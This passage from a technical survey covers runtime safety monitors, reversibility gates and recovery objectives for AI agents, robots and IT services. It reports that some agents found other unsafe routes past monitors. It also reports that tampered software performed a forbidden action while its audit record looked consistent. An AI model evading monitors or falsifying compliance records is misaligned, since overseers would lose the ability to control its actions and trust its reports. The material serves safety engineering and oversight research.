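The long warnings at θ = 0.7 are weak evidence that the monitor works, because it also raised an alarm on every safe run, and an alarm that was always on would give even longer warnings. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but the average warning was under a second in three of the seven scenarios. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is useless if the calculation takes about 0.1 seconds.

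Even perfect predictions would cause some false alarms. If the true probability of staying safe has just fallen to 0.5, half the runs that trigger the alarm at that point will end safely. An engineer should therefore choose θ by weighing the drawbacks of unnecessary interventions against the harm that intervening might prevent.

### What to do when a check fails

In the household tests, ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning identified the rule, the current state and the transition that made a violation likely, and the agent then decided what to do.

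| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks | Completions lost per unsafe outcome avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.91 |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.95 |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.10 |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.29 |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.44 |

When the agent was warned, it lost less than half as many completed tasks per unsafe outcome avoided as it did under any of the stopping rules. But warnings left more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping at the same threshold. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9, the strictest stopping rule, lost 3.8 completed tasks for each further unsafe outcome avoided, which may be worthwhile to prevent a fire but not a broken plate.

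Stopping helps only if the system stops in a safe state. If the household agent stops outside the kitchen while the stove is on, the intervention causes the violation it was meant to prevent. The prediction doesn't reveal this problem, because it describes what the agent would do if it weren't stopped. Warnings also change the agent's behaviour, so a model learned from unmonitored agents may no longer predict it accurately.

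An agent can also find another unsafe way to reach its goal. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents handling transactions in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and note that the finding needs independent replication.

Their review covers 38 studies, and they searched by name for enforcement systems including AgentGuard. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Their example of successful monitoring is a 65.37% reduction in unsafe household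 actions, but Wang and colleagues report the same figure for warnings, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

### A fallback kept ready

A controller can store a recovery plan and check that it still works after each action, instead of predicting what an agent will do. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to teams of robots that move in different ways. Each robot has a stopping manoeuvre suited to its brakes and steering. *SAFTER* uses a similar check for a single walking robot.

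At each step, the filter calculates where the robots would be after their intended actions and simulates their stopping manoeuvres from there. If any two neighbouring robots would come too close before stopping, it mixes the intended actions with the stopping manoeuvres. It first tries 90% of the intended action, then 85%, and keeps reducing the share by five percentage points until the check passes. If no mixture passes, it uses the stopping manoeuvre alone.

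The last option always passes if the robots had a valid stopping plan at the previous step, because the rest of that plan is also valid. The guarantee therefore has no time limit. It requires that the robots behave exactly as modelled and that any two robots can still stop safely at the moment they come within range of each other. It covers separation only at the moments when the controller updates its commands.

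Kim and colleagues tested the filter in 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots, and no two robots came closer than the required distance. With 30 robots, 85.6% reached their goals in time. Without the filter, 90.2% did, but robots came too close at least once in 86% of trials. Enforcing recoverability again reduced the amount of work completed, though by far less than stopping the household agent did.

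When the filter used the same braking model for every robot, 28% of the 30-robot trials had a violation. In another experiment, each robot chose its own mix of the two actions. As a result, in 26 of 50 trials, two robots each passed their own check with actions that were unsafe together. Robots that interact therefore have to use the same mix.

In a physical test with five small robots, the filtered controller brought them all to their goals without a collision, while the unfiltered one caused a collision. The test covered only one arrangement of slow robots, so it shows that the method can run on real machines but doesn't provide a failure rate.

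This method uses no probabilities. To add them, an engineer would need to know how often the stopping manoeuvre fails. If each robot's manoeuvre worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 would stop as planned with probability 0.97. If the robots shared a cause of failure, such as a wet floor, their failures would no longer be independent.

### Whether a tool call can be undone

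Agents that edit files, query databases or send messages rarely have a model as exact as a robot's. Waghmare and Sufi instead assign each tool call to one of five classes. The class can depend on the call's arguments, and a call that no rule covers goes into the strictest class.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing outside the agent. | Act freely. |
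| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly. | Act, then notify. |
| R2 | A known action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost. | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance. |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | Ask each time. |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse the effect or make up for it. | Never act without approval. |

An action qualifies for R1 only if the agent already has permission to restore the old state. A backup that only an administrator can restore is not enough. The full old state must also exist in a saved copy or version history, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because deletion doesn't make the recipients forget it.

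The risk of a call can also depend on earlier calls. A web request is usually harmless, but after an agent has read private data, the same request might leak it. The session guard therefore raises such requests to R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

Restoring the old state can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else change a separate paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy also erased the other person's change. A merge that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit. If both edits affected the same line, the merge left the decision to a person. Under a requirement to "return to the original state", the destructive recovery would count as a success. The safe set for shared data should therefore also require that later legitimate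 work survives.

In other tests, some undo commands worked only in certain circumstances. In the version-control program Git, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An action's name is therefore not enough to show whether its effects are recoverable.

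### What the classes achieved

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one language model and checked where their gate would have required approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The gate would have held that action for approval in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have held it in 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

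In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But both rules would have interrupted most work. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the gate without an approval request. The replay cannot show what people would have approved or how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this match rate as a measure of accuracy, and they don't claim that the classes reduce harm in practice or that recovery is generally reliable. They also mention POLAR, a system that looks for a sequence of calls to reverse a proposed one and rejects calls that fall below a reversibility threshold. POLAR is closer to a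 numerical check than the classes are, but they did not compare the two.

### Choosing where to resume

An agent that can restore its earlier work exactly still has to decide which version to restore. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that saves an approved document, A, and later an edited version, B, that fails a check. A tool call then fails. Starting again would repeat the work on A, while restoring the latest save would bring back B.

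Zhang and Liu require the system to choose a saved version that current evidence supports and an action that the rules permit from that version. If no such pair exists, the system must not continue automatically. This can happen when the approval of A has expired, or when the failed call has already sent a payment that a retry would repeat.

In 20 paired tests with real files, a system that always restored the latest version chose B every time, and one that followed the recorded approvals chose A. A language model then repaired the document successfully in all 40 runs, so a check of only the final document would have missed the wrong choice every time. In temporal logic, F safe (the system eventually reaches a safe state) holds for both systems if the safe set contains every finished document that passes its check. A stricter requirement must limit the states the system may pass through on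 the way.

Saved work can also let a system recover in far fewer attempts. When a scripted eight-step task failed at the last step, starting again took eight more attempts than an uninterrupted run, while resuming from the last valid step took one more. This benefit comes from the saved copy itself, and both restoring systems showed it in these tests.

Zhang and Liu also tested whether permission controls what the system does. In 36 runs, their controller continued in the 12 cases where the rules required it and stopped in the other 24. They then replaced part of the software with a version that changed the policy. The forbidden action took place, and the altered record looked consistent. Comparison with a separate copy of the original policy exposed the change, but only after the action. Such an audit can prevent a false report of compliance, but it doesn't undo the action's effects.

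### Turning labels into probabilities and costs

Neither study of tool-using agents estimates how often recovery works in normal use. The four file restorations, for example, were variants of one fixed procedure. Even if they had been independent trials, four successes out of four would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 0.47.

A useful log would record, for every attempt to undo an action:

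- who made the attempt and with what permissions;
- how long after the action it began;
- whether anyone had changed or seen the result in the meantime;
- how much of the old state came back, and whether later work survived;
- how much time and money the attempt took.

The log should also include unfinished recovery attempts and mistakes that nobody tried to undo, since people are more likely to attempt the easy recoveries. For rare actions, operators could practise recovery on copies of real systems, with delays like those in normal use.

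The delay matters because others may change the data before anyone notices the agent's mistake. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file at random, once every five hours on average. The probability that the file is still unchanged is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, after one hour, but only 0.20 after eight hours. If one in ten of these later edits overlaps the agent's, the probability that a merge would still work after eight hours is e^(−0.16), or about 0.85.

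These figures also help in deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Suppose one agent edit in 200 is a mistake that someone notices after eight hours. Fixing it takes 5 minutes if recovery works and 4 hours if the work has to be redone. Each edit made without approval then adds an average of about 12 seconds of repair time with merging and 58 seconds without it. If a person takes 30 seconds to answer a request for approval and catches every mistake, asking saves time only for files that the agent can't merge.

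An average in seconds is a poor guide when an action could disclose private information, because the harm falls on people who don't benefit from the time saved. For those actions, the operator should limit the probability of disclosure directly. The relevant measure is how often information reaches an outsider, because later attempts can't retrieve it.

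## Availability, repair time and recovery objectives

Operators of power plants, data centres and payment systems already use recovery bounds, and regulators enforce some of them. These bounds are usually averages or deadlines, with no stated probability of meeting them.

### Mean times and availability

The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time for which a system works before it fails. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works again, although many companies read the R as "recovery" or "resolve". Steady-state availability is the share of time for which the system works in the long run:

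availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Over n failures, the system works for about n × MTTF hours and is down for about n × MTTR hours. Availability is the fraction of time the system works, so n cancels and only the ratio of MTTF to MTTR matters. Very different systems can therefore have the same availability. The table assumes exponentially distributed repair times.

| | Short outages | Long outages |
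|---|---|---|
| MTTF | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| MTTR | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Availability | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Hours down per year | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Outages that end within 8 hours | 98% | 33% |
| Outages longer than 8 hours | one in 6 years | one in 20 months |

A vaccine store that stays cold for 8 hours without power is better off with the short outages, even though it will have ten times as many. If a steelworks loses a day's production at every power failure, however brief, the long outages are better because there are fewer of them.

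MTTF, MTTR and availability can all be expressed in temporal logic. If each hour has a cost of 1, an MTTF of at least 1,000 hours is written R≥1000 [F ¬safe], evaluated when the system starts working. An MTTR of at most 2 hours is written R≤2 [F safe], evaluated when the system fails. Availability requires a different operator, S, which CSL provides for long-run probabilities. S≥0.998 [safe] is true if the system spends at least 99.8% of its time in the safe set in the long run.

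### When some failures are permanent

The availability formula applies only if the system recovers from every failure. In the three-state model, a system that always restores has an MTTF of 100 steps and an MTTR of 10, so its availability is 90.9%. If the system always repairs instead, its successful returns take 1.64 steps on average, and the formula gives 98.4%. But a system that always repairs eventually ends up in Lost, so its steady-state availability is 0.

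Always repairing compares better with always restoring over shorter periods. In the first 100 steps, a system that always repairs spends 98% of its time in Safe, compared with 92% for one that always restores. Over 1,000 steps both figures are about 91%, and over 10,000 steps the figure for always repairing falls to 49%.

An operator who replaces lost machines can count the replacement time as part of the repair. If a replacement takes D steps, the mean downtime under repair is 1.64 + D/61 steps, and restore gives higher availability once D exceeds 510. The switching point for the penalty C on loss is also 510, because each step of waiting costs 1.

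### Objectives without a probability

Organisations that plan for a single outage use a different vocabulary. US federal agencies take theirs from Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology known as SP 800-34. NIST defines three limits:

- The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the total time for which the owner will accept the outage of a business process, such as sending invoices.
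- The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time that a system resource, such as a server, can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before the outage to which the organisation can recover its data.

The RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because staff may have to redo lost work once the server is back. If the MTD is 24 hours and redoing the work takes 6, the server has to be running again within 18.

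The RPO limits which states count as recovered. A database restored within an hour from a two-day-old backup meets an 8-hour RTO but misses a 4-hour RPO. Backups every four hours meet a 4-hour RPO if every backup works. If one backup in 100 silently fails, independently of the outage, the organisation meets the RPO with probability 0.99.

None of NIST's definitions includes such a probability. An 8-hour RTO corresponds to the formula F≤8 safe, which is either true or false for a single outage. It becomes a requirement on the system only when it is placed inside a probability bound, such as P≥0.95 [F≤8 safe]. Both systems in the table above could have an 8-hour RTO, although one recovers within 8 hours in 98% of outages and the other in 33%.

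The missing probability also affects how organisations choose the objective. The cost of a disruption rises with its length, while the cost of the recovery solution falls as the permitted time grows. NIST suggests plotting both over time and looking for the point where the curves cross. But a company pays for a mirrored system every year and for a disruption only when one happens. Suppose a mirror costs £100,000 a year and prevents 20-hour outages that would cost £10,000 an hour. The mirror pays for itself if such outages would otherwise occur more than once every two years, but the plot doesn't show how often they occur.

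The crossing point may not be the cheapest choice either. If disruption costs £1,000 an hour and a solution that recovers in t hours costs £64,000/t², the curves cross at 4 hours, where the total is £8,000. Allowing 5 hours for recovery would reduce the total to £7,560.

NIST also calls for annual tests of the recovery plan and the people who carry it out. These tests can find weaknesses, but they are too infrequent to establish a high probability of success. Five passes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 0.55. Showing that it is at least 0.95 takes 59 passes in a row, or 59 years of annual tests.

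### What regulators require

Financial regulators have made some recovery objectives binding. In the European Union, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Its Article 12, which ISO Docs reprints, requires financial firms to consider whether a function is critical and how its failure could affect the market when they set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. The time objectives must ensure that the firm meets its agreed service levels "in extreme scenarios".

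The article also requires firms to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically, according to Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures*. A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source. Where the law requires a secondary processing site, that site must be far enough away to have a distinct risk profile, according to Advisera's *Article 12*. These rules guard against common-cause failures of a system and its backups.

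UK regulators focus on the service that customers receive. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to set a limit on acceptable disruption, called an impact tolerance, for each important business service. Firms must ensure they can stay within these tolerances. The Bank of England (2021) describes testing against "severe but plausible" scenarios as a way to find vulnerabilities.

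The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* summarises joint proposals that set a higher standard, "extreme" but plausible, for financial market infrastructures such as clearing houses. The proposals also ask firms to consider harm beyond their own commercial interests when deciding which services are important. JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* says that regulators expect a firm to notify them if it misses a tolerance.

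A time-based impact tolerance sets a deadline for reaching a safe state in every severe but plausible scenario. If Σ is the set of these scenarios and τ is the tolerance, then F≤τ safe must hold for each scenario in Σ. This resembles a guarantee against an opponent with limited power, because it covers only the cases within a limit. A firm that draws up its own scenarios can therefore weaken the requirement by leaving out a hard one, without changing τ.

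Turning the tolerance into a probability requires an estimate of the share of actual disruptions that the scenarios cover. If they cover 98%, and the firm recovers in time from 99% of those, then it recovers in time from at least 97% of all disruptions. Regulators may have good reason not to ask for this number, since a firm could report a precise figure without enough outage data to support it.

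### Evidence against MTTR

MTTR is a poor guide to whether recovery is improving. Štěpán Davidovič tested the metric in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. The test used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random samples.

Davidovič's simulation used incident data from three companies. Each run took two random samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one sample by 10% to represent a product that always worked, and compared the samples to see whether MTTR showed the improvement. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists the number of incidents, and Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results.

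| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which MTTR got worse | Runs in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

A manager at company B would have seen a longer MTTR 40% of the time and might have cancelled a product that worked. Davidovič concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions about incidents or tracking trends in them.

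This happens because incident durations vary widely. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis, approximates company B's incident durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve and a few incidents last far longer than the rest. The fitted distribution has a mean of 153 minutes and a standard deviation of 297 minutes. With about 51 incidents in each sample, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 56 minutes, while the true improvement is only 15 minutes. Under a normal approximation, MTTR would get worse in 39% of runs, close to the 40% found in the simulation.

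According to *Measuring Incident Duration*, Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile also failed, and that the geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale) barely worked with samples above 500. The later analysis applied a standard significance test to the logarithms and needed even more data. With 100 incidents before the change and 100 after, the test detected a 10% reduction in 8% of runs. With 4,000 in each group, it detected the reduction in 96% of runs, but a company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect all 8,000.

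Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a repeat of the 10% experiment on a public database of incident reports. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer, and its results were still sometimes wrong. Nash traces MTTR to production lines, where the same parts break repeatedly and take a predictable time to fix. Software incidents vary more, and engineers often have to judge when one began or ended.

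*Measuring Incident Duration* still argues against abandoning durations. With 100 incidents in each group, its test detected a halving of duration in 98% of runs, and data pooled from many companies can reveal smaller differences. Davidovič also allowed exceptions for very large changes, such as an 80% reduction, and for very large samples, such as failure records from a company with huge numbers of hard disks.

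MTTR can also rise when a company becomes more reliable. Suppose a company has 90 outages of 10 minutes and 10 outages of 10 hours in a year, which gives an MTTR of 69 minutes. If it prevents all the short outages, its MTTR rises to 10 hours, although its customers are better off. De Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives. In this example, rewarding a team for a low MTTR would give it no reason to prevent the short outages.

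These findings concern estimates of the mean from incident logs, so they do not rule out a bound on expected recovery time as a requirement. Checking a deadline also takes less data than detecting a trend. If 94 of 100 comparable outages ended within 8 hours, the company can be 95% confident that at least 88% of such outages end within that time, but it could not tell from the same log whether its repairs had become 10% faster.

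### Long outages and open ones

The mean outage that customers experience is longer than the MTTR, because a long outage affects more of them. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives the example of a service with a median outage of 30 minutes, in which one outage in 100 lasts at least 10 hours. Its MTTR is just over an hour, but Brooker puts the mean that customers experience at about 6 hours.

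For an outage of random length X, a customer who arrives at a random moment during downtime meets an outage with mean length

E[X²] / E[X].

With Brooker's lognormal distribution, the mean outage weighted by duration is about 6 hours. A customer who arrives during an outage arrives halfway through on average, so the mean remaining wait is about 3 hours, which matches his printed formula. For the part swap that usually takes 1 step but sometimes takes 901, the mean is 10 steps per outage but about 812 when weighted by duration. These weighted figures measure the harm to customers better than the MTTR does, but they depend so heavily on the longest outages that they can't be estimated well from a short log.

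A second distortion comes from averaging the repair times of closed incidents only. Long outages are more likely to still be open when someone compiles the data, so leaving out open incidents makes the average too short. FireHydrant's *The Incident Benchmark Report*, for example, draws on 53,034 resolved incidents.

Suppose 100 outages begin at the same moment, with exponentially distributed durations that average 20 hours. After 10 hours, about 39 have ended, and those lasted 4.6 hours on average. An analyst can correct this underestimate by dividing the total outage hours so far, including those of the 61 outages still open, by the number that have ended. The total is about 787 hours, and dividing it by 39 gives about 20 hours, the correct mean.

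This correction assumes a constant repair rate, but the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, does not. Each time an outage ends, the method computes the share of outages still under way that ended at that moment. It then combines these shares into the probability of recovery within t hours, which is the probability needed for P≥p [F≤t safe]. The method cannot estimate this probability for times longer than the longest observed, and it assumes that outages still under way at the cut-off are otherwise like the rest.

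If some outages never end, waiting longer to compile the data does not remove the bias. The average over closed cases then tends to the conditional expectation E[cost | F safe], which leaves out every loss.

### The cost of restoring a lake

Ecologists face a similar measurement problem, and one of their definitions of resilience uses the cost of recovery. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) studies lakes polluted with phosphorus from fertiliser. A lake is clear with little phosphorus and turbid with too much. The manager wants a clear lake, while the surrounding farmers want to keep using enough fertiliser to make a profit.

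Let c(y) be the lowest cost of restoring the desired condition from state y by a time limit T. The cost is 0 if the system never loses the condition and infinite if nobody can restore it by T. If D(x) is the set of states to which an anticipated disturbance could move the system from x, then

resilience(x) = min over y in D(x) of 1/c(y).

This definition combines the best policy with the worst anticipated disturbance. It also requires the analyst to state the desired condition, disturbances, available actions, form of cost and time limit, none of which an MTTR specifies.

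In Martin's model, the amount of phosphorus P changes at the rate

L − bP + rP^q/(m^q + P^q),

where L is the inflow from farms, b the share of phosphorus that the lake loses per unit of time, and the last term the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. Martin sets r = m = 1 and q = 8, and the value of b then determines whether the lake can recover:

- **b = 2:** the lake is reversible. The phosphorus level follows the inflow up and down without a sudden jump.
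- **b = 0.8:** a clear lake jumps to the turbid state when the inflow exceeds about 0.51. It clears again only if the inflow falls below about 0.14.
- **b = 0.4:** the jump comes at about 0.23, and the lake then stays turbid even if the inflow stops completely.

The turbid state of the last lake is a lost state if the manager can only reduce the inflow, but perhaps not if the manager can also remove the sediment.

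Martin compares two costs. The first is the time the lake spends turbid, with no loss to the farmers allowed. The second allows losses and adds them, with a weight, to that time. The best policy under the second cost cuts the inflow below the profitable level for a while so that the lake clears sooner. Neither cost includes the manager's own expenses, so either could be low even if the restoration bankrupted the agency.

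Martin sets the time limit at T = 50, so a lake that needs 51 units of time to recover has a resilience of zero, the same as one that never recovers. An analyst should therefore try several time limits before concluding that a lake cannot be restored.

Martin does not assign probabilities to disturbances. Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant (2013), in *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics*, extend the framework to stochastic systems. They separate strong, rare disturbances from everyday uncertainty and describe resilience as recovering a property and then keeping it. In the durability notation, such a requirement is a lower bound on Pr(F[0,α] G[0,β) safe) after the disturbance. It could apply to a lake that clears one summer and turns turbid the next.

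### What carries over to AI

Deadlines carry over to AI systems most easily, because stating one needs no failure data. A hospital that uses an AI to schedule operations could require its staff to restore a working schedule within 8 hours, with probability at least 0.95:

⟨⟨staff⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F≤8 schedule works]

The hospital would set the limit based on the harm to patients and list the scenarios to which it applies, as with an impact tolerance. The list should include one scenario in which the AI is off and one in which it keeps changing the schedule while staff try to repair it.

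The hospital can also run drills, switching the AI off on purpose and timing the staff, with backups on a system that the AI cannot alter, much as DORA requires for restored data. Monthly drills would still have to succeed every time for almost five years to support the 0.95. The drills also have to resemble real failures, which rarely begin at a scheduled time with all staff present.

The statistics transfer less well to AI services. Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year and its developer replaces the model every two months, so that each version has about 17 incidents. The test in *Measuring Incident Duration* would detect a halving of the repair time between two versions only about one time in three. Combining versions gives a larger sample, but only helps if they fail in similar ways. Worn hard disks fail in much the same way, but a new model may have new abilities and permissions,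 and so new ways to fail. Operators of many copies of one model may collect data faster, but a shared flaw can make all the copies fail together, which counts as only one event.

The largest difference is who carries out the recovery. Engineers who restart a failed server are separate from it, but if an AI monitors the service, manages the backups and writes the repairs, its failure can stop all of that work. An MTTR from normal operation then measures recovery with the AI's help. For example, if the AI fixes 95% of outages in an hour, and the 5% that it causes take the staff 40 hours, the MTTR is just under 3 hours. Operators should report the recovery time for AI failures separately, even though this leaves fewer cases for each estimate.

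Recovery point objectives also need to change, because they depend on knowing when the problem began. After a power cut, the latest backup is normally sound. But an AI's subtle errors in a database may go unnoticed for days, and every backup since the first error contains some of them. If the time until someone notices is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, and a company keeps backups for 30 days, then in 5% of cases no clean copy remains. Keeping them for 90 days would reduce this to about one case in 8,000. Restoring a clean copy would still discard an average of 10 days' work, unless the staff could separate the AI's changes from everyone else's.
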